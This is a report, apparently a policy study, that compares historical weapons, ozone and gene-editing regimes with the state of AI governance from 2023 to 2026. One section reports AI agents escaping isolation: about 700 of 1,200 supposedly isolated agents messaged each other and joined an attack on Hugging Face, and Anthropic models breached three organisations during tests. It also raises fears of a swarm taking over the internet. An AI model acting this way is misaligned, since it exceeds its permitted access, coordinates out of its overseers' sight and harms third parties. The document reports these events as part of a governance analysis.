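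Inspectors did not stop all cheating under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American strikes after a nerve-gas attack near Damascus, and OPCW investigators later blamed its government for further chemical attacks. Members can demand a surprise inspection of any site, but none is known to have done so. A right to inspect, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, matters less if states are reluctant to use it.

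The comparison suggests that shared condemnation can discourage open use of a weapon but not secret preparation, which inspectors do much to curb. It isn't a clean test, because the chemical treaty came after the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow had already agreed to destroy most of their stocks. Chemical weapons are also easier to inspect, since they are stored by the tonne, while a laboratory can grow germs from a small sample with the same equipment it uses to make vaccines. A training run on 100,000 chips is more like a chemical arsenal in this respect, and research on more efficient training is more like a biological weapons programme.

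### Editing human embryos

The gene-editing tool CRISPR, introduced in 2012, made it much easier to change the DNA of human embryos. These changes are called germline edits because a child born from the embryo could pass them on. In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit whose organisers said it would be irresponsible to create children from edited embryos until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. Many countries already had laws against doing so. China's guidelines forbade it in fertility clinics but included no clear criminal penalty.

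In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Several foreign scientists had known or suspected what he planned, and some had advised him against it, but nobody stopped him or alerted the public. The norm against such editing was clear enough for most scientists to condemn him immediately, but worried colleagues had nowhere to report their suspicions and nobody had a duty to investigate.

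A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019, and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime punishable by up to seven years. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis and colleagues, 2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy banned starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and that none expressly allowed it. In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended a registry and a way to report suspected violations, but no international inspectorate exists.

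The only further birth scientists have confirmed is a third child from He's own project. This could mean that the norm survived its first serious violation, that the penalty frightened imitators, or both. In 2025, however, several American start-ups said they wanted to research embryo editing, so the norm may weaken if the technique becomes safer and more profitable.

No government expected edited babies to give it power over a rival, so the case offers little evidence about competition between states. It is better evidence about developers' norms. Nearly every scientist in the field held back, but one person still broke the norm. That level of compliance would not be enough if a single violation could put everyone at risk, as MIRI fears with superintelligence.

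### The cases compared

| Case | Order of events | Shared norm before the body? | Inspection? | Did powerful states gain? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Detailed plan, then rival plans and deadlock | Against use, among the American public; not for international control | Proposed | Neither side thought so | Failure and an arms race |
| IAEA, 1957 | Modest agency, then wider powers | Weak | Limited at first | Yes, at little cost | Lasted and grew |
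| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Agency, UN resolution, then treaty | Partly | Yes, for states without the bomb | Yes, they kept their weapons | Nine nuclear states today |
| Nuclear taboo | Norm, then agreements that support it | Yes, but no body enforces it | Not needed to detect use | The United States long resisted it | No use in war since 1945, but huge arsenals |
| Ozone, 1985–87 | National bans, weak treaty, then binding cuts | In some countries | No, but scientists can measure the gases | Yes | Almost complete phase-out |
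| Biological weapons, 1972 | Ban on use, then ban on possession | Yes | No | The United States gave up little | Large secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Ban on use, then inspected disarmament | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Declared stocks destroyed, some attacks |
| Germline editing | Norm, violation, then tougher law | Yes, among scientists | No | Little at stake | One known violator |

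### Diplomats' parking fines

Historical cases differ in too many ways to separate the effect of norms from that of enforcement, but a study of parking tickets was able to do so. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Fisman and Miguel (2007) studied United Nations diplomats in New York. Until 2002, diplomatic immunity let them ignore parking fines, so whether they parked legally depended on their own standards. Between 1997 and 2002, they left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, worth over $18 million.

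Diplomats from countries that surveys rate as more corrupt left many more tickets unpaid. Kuwait's diplomats averaged roughly 250 unpaid tickets each a year, while those from Norway, Sweden, Canada and Japan had none. They all lived in the same city under the same rules, so the difference probably reflects norms they brought from home. Diplomats from countries with a less favourable view of the United States also left more tickets unpaid, which suggests that people feel less bound by the rules of a country they dislike.

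In October 2002 the city gained the power to remove the official plates of cars with more than two unpaid tickets, and the US government could deduct what a country owed from its foreign aid. Unpaid tickets fell by almost 98 per cent, and even Kuwait's average dropped below one a year, though nobody had changed the diplomats' culture.

The case of diplomats' parking in New York is good evidence that enforcement can work quickly on people who don't share the norm behind it. It also shows that norms matter most when enforcement is absent, which is roughly the current situation between states on frontier AI. But New York could already see every badly parked car, and it could punish diplomats because the host government had power over their plates. No government has that kind of power over both the United States and China. The stakes were also tiny, and diplomats lost nothing to a rival by parking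 legally.

### Agreements with and without penalties

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) reports an experiment that is closer to a treaty because the participants had to govern themselves. Students in groups of eight divided their tokens each round between a safe investment and a shared resource, which stood for something like a fishery. The shared resource paid well at first but less as the group put more into it. Each student had a reason to invest heavily in it, even though everyone would earn more if they all held back.

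Some groups could talk, some could pay a small fee to fine another member, and some could do both. The table shows how much groups with 25 tokens per person gained from the shared resource, as a percentage of the most they could have gained. The last column subtracts fees and fines.

| What the group could do | Before costs | After costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21 | 21 |
| Talk once | 55 | 55 |
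| Talk repeatedly | 73 | 73 |
| Fine each other, without talking | 37 | 9 |
| Talk once, with fines imposed by the experimenters | 85 | 67 |
| Talk once and choose their own system of fines | 93 | 90 |

Talking helped groups a lot, even though nobody could enforce what they agreed. Fines without an agreement left people worse off than no fines, because they fined one another often, sometimes out of revenge, and wasted the gains. The groups that chose their own fines did best and rarely had to use them.

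If the same held for AI, sanctions without a shared idea of what counts as a violation would be a bad starting point. American chip controls, which China regards as an attack, look like fines imposed without discussion. An agreed standard with agreed penalties would work better than either alone. The result supports designing norms and institutions together, since the students reached their understanding and set up their penalties in the same conversation.

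The experiment leaves out the hardest parts of the AI problem. Students who could fine each other could see what everyone had invested, so they had nothing to verify. They were equals, played many rounds, and could recover from a bad round. Groups that chose fines may also have been more cooperative to begin with, which may explain part of the difference between 67 and 90 that would otherwise be attributed to having a choice.

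### A catastrophe with an unknown threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty*, studied whether fear of a shared disaster is enough to produce cooperation. They put players in groups of ten and gave each player 20 chips to contribute to a common effort. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each to contribute, and the rest cost €1 each. Each chip contributed earned every player €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Players could propose targets and make pledges, but nobody could enforce them.

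When everyone knew the threshold was 150 chips, most groups reached it. If the other nine players each give 15 chips, or 135 in total, the tenth can complete the 150 by also giving 15, which costs €6 and avoids a €15 loss. Each player therefore wants to contribute as long as the others do. This is the middle range of the worked example, where the outcome depends on trust.

In another version, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every number equally likely. Each extra chip in that range cut the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction was worth €0.15 to the player who gave the chip, plus €0.05 from the ordinary return, while an expensive chip cost €1. The same chip was worth €2 to the whole group. The group would have done best by giving everything, but each player did better by giving less. Cooperation collapsed, as players proposed ambitious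 targets, pledged less, and then gave less than they had pledged.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss reduced cooperation far less. Players who knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20 cooperated about as well as before.

This result is discouraging for AI, because nobody knows how much computation would produce an uncontrollable system, if any amount would. The gap between Belfield's and MIRI's thresholds partly reflects that uncertainty. Raskin expects fear of losing together to end the race, but in this experiment fear worked only when the players knew how much restraint would save them.

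Governments can agree on an arbitrary limit, such as 10²⁴ operations, without knowing where the real danger begins. The nuclear taboo depends on a similarly clear line, between using any nuclear weapon and using none. But going slightly past an arbitrary limit has no automatic consequence, so developers need another reason to stay within it, either a penalty that states impose or a norm that developers take seriously. Better safety research could also narrow the range in which the danger might begin, a practical benefit of the research centres that some people call a CERN for AI.

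The experiment can't show how governments would behave when one of them expects to gain from crossing the line. Its players gained a little money by contributing less, but none could dominate the others. It also assumed that everyone accepted the catastrophe was real, and many AI researchers and officials don't.

### What the record says about order

Most of the inspectorates that worked had some existing norm to build on. States had condemned poison gas for almost seventy years before they agreed to inspect each other for it. The exceptions involve weak states. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors destroyed a large amount of Iraq's weaponry despite its government's resistance. The Security Council could impose inspections on a defeated country but not on one of its permanent members. Niebuhr's claim that institutions need a community to support them therefore holds up fairly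 well among states of similar power.

But the norm needed beforehand was often modest. The IAEA started with little more than a common interest in civilian nuclear power, and the Vienna Convention started with an agreement to study the ozone layer. Neither required a new way of thinking about rivalry. Both cases count against the strong culture-first view, in which diplomacy has to wait for a deep change in people's values. They are consistent with Finnemore and Sikkink's account, in which written rules help a norm spread before most states have accepted it.

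Norms without inspection did best against acts that everybody could see, such as exploding a nuclear bomb, and did badly against hidden work, including the Soviet biological programme and He's experiment. Training an AI model is also mostly hidden. Cultural change could make an AI inspectorate possible and persuade staff to talk to it, but past cases give little reason to expect cultural change to replace inspection.

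The interests of powerful states explain the results at least as well as whether norms or institutions came first. The superpowers gained from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the main CFC producers gained from the Montreal Protocol, while Stalin expected to lose from the Baruch Plan. But interests also changed. Substitutes for CFCs changed DuPont's interests, and mutual vulnerability changed what the United States and the Soviet Union wanted from each other. In the ozone case, the institution itself caused part of the change.

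On balance, the earlier cases suggest that norms and institutions strengthened each other, usually starting with a limited norm among officials and experts and an institution that required little of powerful states. The evidence is thin because the cases are few, famous and different in many ways, and people tend to remember institutions that lasted. Conditions may also have been better then. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) suggests that formal treaties were more likely to gain support at the end of the Second World War than today.

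Reinforcement also took time. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning and the Montreal Protocol, and almost 25 between Hiroshima and the Non-Proliferation Treaty taking effect. Governments spent those years learning what their first agreements had missed, and the IAEA got a second chance to improve its inspections because of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. An AI agreement that began with incident reports and joint testing could grow in the same way if the systems it left unregulated stayed controllable in the meantime.

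## What has changed in opinion and in agreements since 2023

The record for advanced AI covers less than four years, far less than the nuclear and ozone cases, but it is still a useful test because opinion and events both moved quickly. If culture is the main obstacle to agreements, they should have become easier to reach as norms shifted. If the main obstacle is rival interests, norms could shift a long way without the United States or China giving anything up.

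### Where things stood in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American campaign group, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it. Altman and Amodei did not, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Researchers such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender objected that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored present misuse. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no government made a rule because of it and no leading laboratory paused.

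In May 2023 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That month, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) said the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" to inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It also suggested that developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grew each year.

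In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. In it, they acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm.

Calls from executives for a slower pace and government declarations of concern were therefore not new in 2026. Later events count as a change only if they go further than those of 2023.

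### What the public wants

In Pew Research Center polls, Americans had become more worried about AI by 2023 and have stayed about as worried since. Pew regularly asks how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who said they were more concerned than excited rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and was 50 per cent in 2025.

Other pollsters have asked about rules for AI, including Gallup in spring 2025 and FLI that autumn. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

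| Survey | Date and sample | Question, in brief | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | July–August 2023, 11,201 adults | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? | 52 per cent more concerned |
| Pew | June 2025, 5,023 adults | The same | 50 per cent more concerned |
| Gallup | April–May 2025, 3,128 adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80 per cent for rules, 9 per cent for speed |
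| FLI | September–October 2025, 2,000 adults | When should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64 per cent said never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable |
| Annenberg, in Hendrix | Early 2026 | Has the government done too little to regulate AI? | 65 per cent said yes (77 per cent of Democrats, 53 per cent of Republicans) |

FLI campaigns on the subject, so its result deserves more caution than Gallup's, but the two agree. All five surveys covered only Americans. People might also answer differently if asked to weigh safety rules against losing a lead to China, which is how officials usually see the choice.

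These figures add to the evidence against starting with the public, because majority support for caution has not yet produced a strong federal law. Votes would be a better sign of a norm than poll answers.

The podcast host Rob Wiblin discusses the November 2026 US elections in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the swing, though he wants Congress to act on AI and so may be inclined to see a mandate. He also reports that 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly.

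Even so, Congress may not pass a strong law. An AI bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which would take four Republicans if every Democrat agreed. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even with every Democrat it would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Wiblin expects that to be difficult, but he thinks narrower measures, such as action against chip smuggling and protection for whistleblowers, could pass by large margins. Either would make an international agreement easier to verify later.

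Members of Congress had already drafted stronger bills. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. Their definition includes any system that matches human cognitive performance, so it would cover much of what this report calls advanced AI.

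### What the people who build AI have said

The security incidents of 2026 came before most of the new warnings. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face during a security test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In late November an attack on the computers of Britain's work and pensions ministry forced services offline. The prime minister said the speed of the attack suggested that AI tools had helped.

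The Indian Express reported in *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* that more than 1,300 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in July, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to regulate AI and slow it down. Scher and colleagues estimated that the top companies employ about 5,000 researchers, so the signatories would be about a quarter of them if all were researchers, which they probably weren't. Signing a letter is also much easier than refusing to work.

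Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, saying he saw more than a 10 per cent chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, so he probably gave up a lot of money. His resignation is better evidence of conscience than a signature, but one resignation can't show whether companies would replace staff who refused.

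A few days after Coxon resigned, his former chief executive, Amodei (2026), changed his position on slowing AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and the Hugging Face attack had made him fear that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He still thought the 2023 pause letter had made little sense, because studying the weak models of that time would have taught people little about controlling dangerous ones, but he argued that an extra year or two would now be well spent.

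Amodei proposed three steps in an essay. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He described the first step as the key to verifying the rest and committed Anthropic to it. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day, and Hassabis and Musk also supported the essay.

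Amodei thinks this might spread through what he calls a race to the top. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those rivals then become much more interested in the practices. In this theory, competition for staff reinforces the norm. Altman's promise fits, since he made it without any penalty, treaty or inspector. Amodei also thinks the method has limits, because his second step includes forms of coordination that are legally difficult without government support. Competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves, so a missing rule is part of the obstacle to that step.

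At the end of November both companies went into more detail. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a US law:

- Developers would have to assess a model's risks.
- Outsiders would test and audit it.
- Evaluators would work inside each company.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without people involved.
- Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before making further advances.

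Under the speed limit, the most concrete idea, a developer that trained a much more capable model could not use it to help build the next one for perhaps 60 to 90 days. Amodei still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first would limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, though the limit could rise over time. The second is that developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman would measure capability largely by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely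 words.

Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity threshold wouldn't become outdated as training became more efficient. But nobody knows a model's perplexity until it has been at least partly trained. Companies would also have to test their models on the same text, which none of the models had seen, and an outsider would have to check the results.

Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control, and that every frontier laboratory should make the same commitment. This position goes beyond what OpenAI had written in 2023 and is almost exactly the norm that culture-first campaigners want.

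### What the companies have done

Companies' conduct is harder to interpret. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its best-known promise, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, published by Semafor, reported that the company had dropped this pledge for cases where it had no significant lead over a competitor. In the terms of the worked example, Anthropic had promised to hold back whatever its rivals did, and it now promised to do so only when holding back was fairly safe. Most Americans wanted more caution when Anthropic, the company most associated with it, made this change.

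Later in the year both companies slowed some of their work. OpenAI paused training on GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, for a little over two weeks in the summer, and in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Since mid-October Anthropic has let six METR researchers see its new models with access similar to an employee's, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. After finding more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, Anthropic delayed the main training phase of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security. It has also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model to improve later ones for the first 14 days after training.

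These measures go beyond anything the companies did in 2023. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has estimated how much time they would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median delays, with a lot of uncertainty around each:

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
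|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every improved model | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

The six-week training delay gains less time than either. Lifland's model estimates a gain of two or three days, because research continues while the training run waits. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, and four weeks is about 8 per cent of one year, but he calls the 14-day wait a small first step.

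The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared the industry to a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour through fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After reading the second essay, he revised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous systems, in which case six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days at most.

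Both companies also kept selling new models, which neither had promised to stop doing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the month it listed its shares, as the Bulgarian news site Actualno reported in *Страх от загуба на контрол*. The new norm has so far delayed the companies by weeks and led to some security work, while the commercial race continues.

The pauses could support any of several views. On a culture-first reading, conscience and disapproval had grown strong enough to change behaviour without an inspectorate. But OpenAI paused after its own systems failed, and those failures could have led to lawsuits, lost customers and government action. Like NASA after the Apollo 1 fire, a company that pauses to repair its own security may be acting out of self-interest and might not pause over a danger shared by everyone.

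OpenAI's complaint that it could not tell whether rivals followed comparable standards supports the case for putting institutions first. A company already willing to make some sacrifices was asking for information that a norm can't supply. Embedded evaluators are a modest way to supply it. If METR worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, one organisation would know whether each was keeping its commitments. That would raise p, the chance of catching a racer, without a treaty. But the evaluators are there at the company's invitation, and a company faces no penalty for asking them to leave.

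### What governments have set up

The United Nations has the two newest permanent bodies. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025 with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The panel assesses evidence but cannot set or enforce rules (The Next Web, *UN's first global AI science panel*, 2026). Its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, found more than 40 sets of AI governance rules and ethical guidelines worldwide, which were inconsistent and rarely tested to see whether they worked. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which the technology moves on while governments wait for reliable data. In September the panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling".

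The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists the initiatives that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, announced there: a child safety pledge, a network for sharing skills, a global fund for AI, and a scheme for reporting environmental impact. None of these concerns the training of frontier models, though all may be worthwhile. One would expect this from a consensus body whose most powerful members disagree about the main question.

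China proposed a world AI organisation in July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face attack. *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), by the Chinese legal scholar Jianyun Huang, sets out a possible design. States would sign a general convention and add detailed protocols as they reached agreement. The organisation would harmonise safety standards, monitor compliance and help poorer countries get technology and computing power. It would leave military AI to other treaties, and so omit much of what the two leading states fear from each other. The design is Huang's own, so it doesn't show what Beijing would accept.

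The most ambitious multilateral text is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched on 21 September 2026. It asks developers to test models before release and give independent evaluators access, and asks governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring governments together when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds.

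Reports differ slightly on how many signed the call for global oversight. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counts 22 political leaders, including the president of the European Commission, while The Indian Express counts 20 countries and the EU. Aguirre's *Statement* (FLI, 2026) refers to 22 countries. The text stayed open for more signatures. On any of these counts, the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya signed, and those of the United States, China, Britain, France and India did not.

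The US and Chinese governments have dealt with each other separately. After President Xi's state visit in September, they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary still described the talks as yet to take place.

In the United States, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development*. Nobody can enforce these promises in court.

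The latest proposal came from Britain on 30 November, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is due to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

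| Initiative | Members | Legal force | Verification | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | None | None | Preliminary report published |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | None | None | First meeting held in July |
| China's world AI organisation | States that choose to join | Would need a founding agreement | Compliance monitoring, in Huang's design | Proposed in July 2025 |
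| Call for Control | About 20 countries and the EU | None | Asks states to explore a body that could enable it | Open for signature |
| US–China channel and dialogue | United States, China | Political promise | None announced | Talks planned in November |
| White House accord | US president and six companies | Voluntary | Auditors hired by the companies | Auditors due by 31 December |
| Manchester Compact | G20, if it agrees | Undecided | Independent experts, in Britain's outline | Proposed; leaders' summit in November 2027 |

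None of these initiatives limits training runs or gives one country's inspectors the right to enter another's data centres, and neither did the 2023 Bletchley declaration. Governments are now more explicit that they lack a verification body, which the declaration did not ask for.

The UN's work on cyber security shows how long the next step can take. The Indian Express points out that a group of government experts first met in 2004 and in 2015 agreed on 11 norms of responsible conduct. More than a decade later, the norms are still voluntary and attacks on critical infrastructure continue. A process that began in 2025 and moved at the same speed would produce voluntary norms in 2036. The article therefore recommends making a few rules binding from the start, including independent testing above a compute threshold and advance notice of large training runs. Both rules resemble the first stages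 of Belfield's licensing system.

### Who signed and who stayed out

The list of signatories to the Call for Control fits the interests view well. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. The first two lead the AI race, Britain is home to Google DeepMind, and France has Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of large models. Most signatories have no frontier laboratory, so the text would restrain other countries' companies. The fit isn't perfect, because the United Arab Emirates signed despite its large investments in AI, and India did not sign although it has no leading developer.

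Twenty-two countries would be about 11 per cent of the UN's members, well short of the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expected a norm to reach its tipping point, and the two critical states are missing. Both had signed the Bletchley Declaration. They are probably missing now both because the new text requires much more and because their governments have become warier of any text as the stakes have risen.

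The signatories could go beyond a declaration by restricting access to their markets. Aguirre wants every country to license AI companies and bar those that fail basic safety requirements from its market. The signatories include several large economies, so together they could impose a real penalty, F, on American developers without Washington's consent. The Call doesn't commit them to this, and doing it would invite American retaliation, so upholding the norm would start to hurt them.

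President Trump's position is the hardest evidence to classify. WLRN reported that on 14 September he dismissed the company heads' calls for regulation and called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". At the UN a week later he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. If he means what he says, the obstacle is his belief about the danger, which a convincing briefing or a worse incident might change. But he may be speaking to protect the United States' lead, in which case the obstacle is an interest and better information would not help much. He would behave the same way under either explanation until he came to accept the danger. Yet he also agreed to the incident channel with China, which doesn't require either side to give up its position and would help both if something went wrong.

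Britain offers a clearer case of an official view changing. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the AI Security Institute warned Burnham that AI might outgrow people's ability to supervise it if development continued on its current course, though it stressed how uncertain this was. Burnham based his appeal on the institute's letter, and said it was "unbelievable" how quickly the subject had risen in importance since he took office in July. His government had not signed the Call in September, but by the end of November it was proposing much the same things. A technical assessment by the government's own experts seems to explain much of this change, without any wider change in how British officials think about rivalry. However, Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants an achievement to show for it. It also gives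 up little by making the proposal until somebody has to sign a binding text.

### Whether the incidents worked as a crisis

Almost everything governments announced in the autumn of 2026 came within five months of the Hugging Face attack, which seems to support Chatham House's view that only a crisis makes governments act. The scale of the response is surprising, though. Amodei notes that the attack hurt nobody and did very little economic damage, whereas the far costlier WannaCry attack barely changed international rules. Governments and companies seem to have reacted to what the attack suggested about the next one, which is encouraging for people who hope that warnings can prompt action without a disaster.

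None of the results is binding, which is less encouraging. Chatham House expected a mild shock to leave interests unchanged, and this one did. The UN panel and China's proposal also predate the attack, so the crisis view doesn't explain them, but neither involved a leading state giving anything up.

Lifland thinks voluntary national measures can't solve the problem even if they grow. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a deal like the one MIRI has drafted. If the talks failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei objects that a pause could let an authoritarian state build the technology first.

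They disagree mostly about how likely it is that the other side would also hold back. Little that happened between 2023 and 2026 helps to estimate this, because neither government has offered the other a limit that it would itself have to keep.

The G20 could provide better evidence, since the United States and China are both members and a compact would need both to agree. Burnham admits that the world can't wait until the leaders meet in November 2027. If the leaders adopt his four guardrails at that meeting without inspections or limits, the result will be much like Bletchley with a stronger norm. A compact that let outside experts into American and Chinese laboratories, without a worse incident first, would be strong evidence against the view that rival interests make such access impossible.
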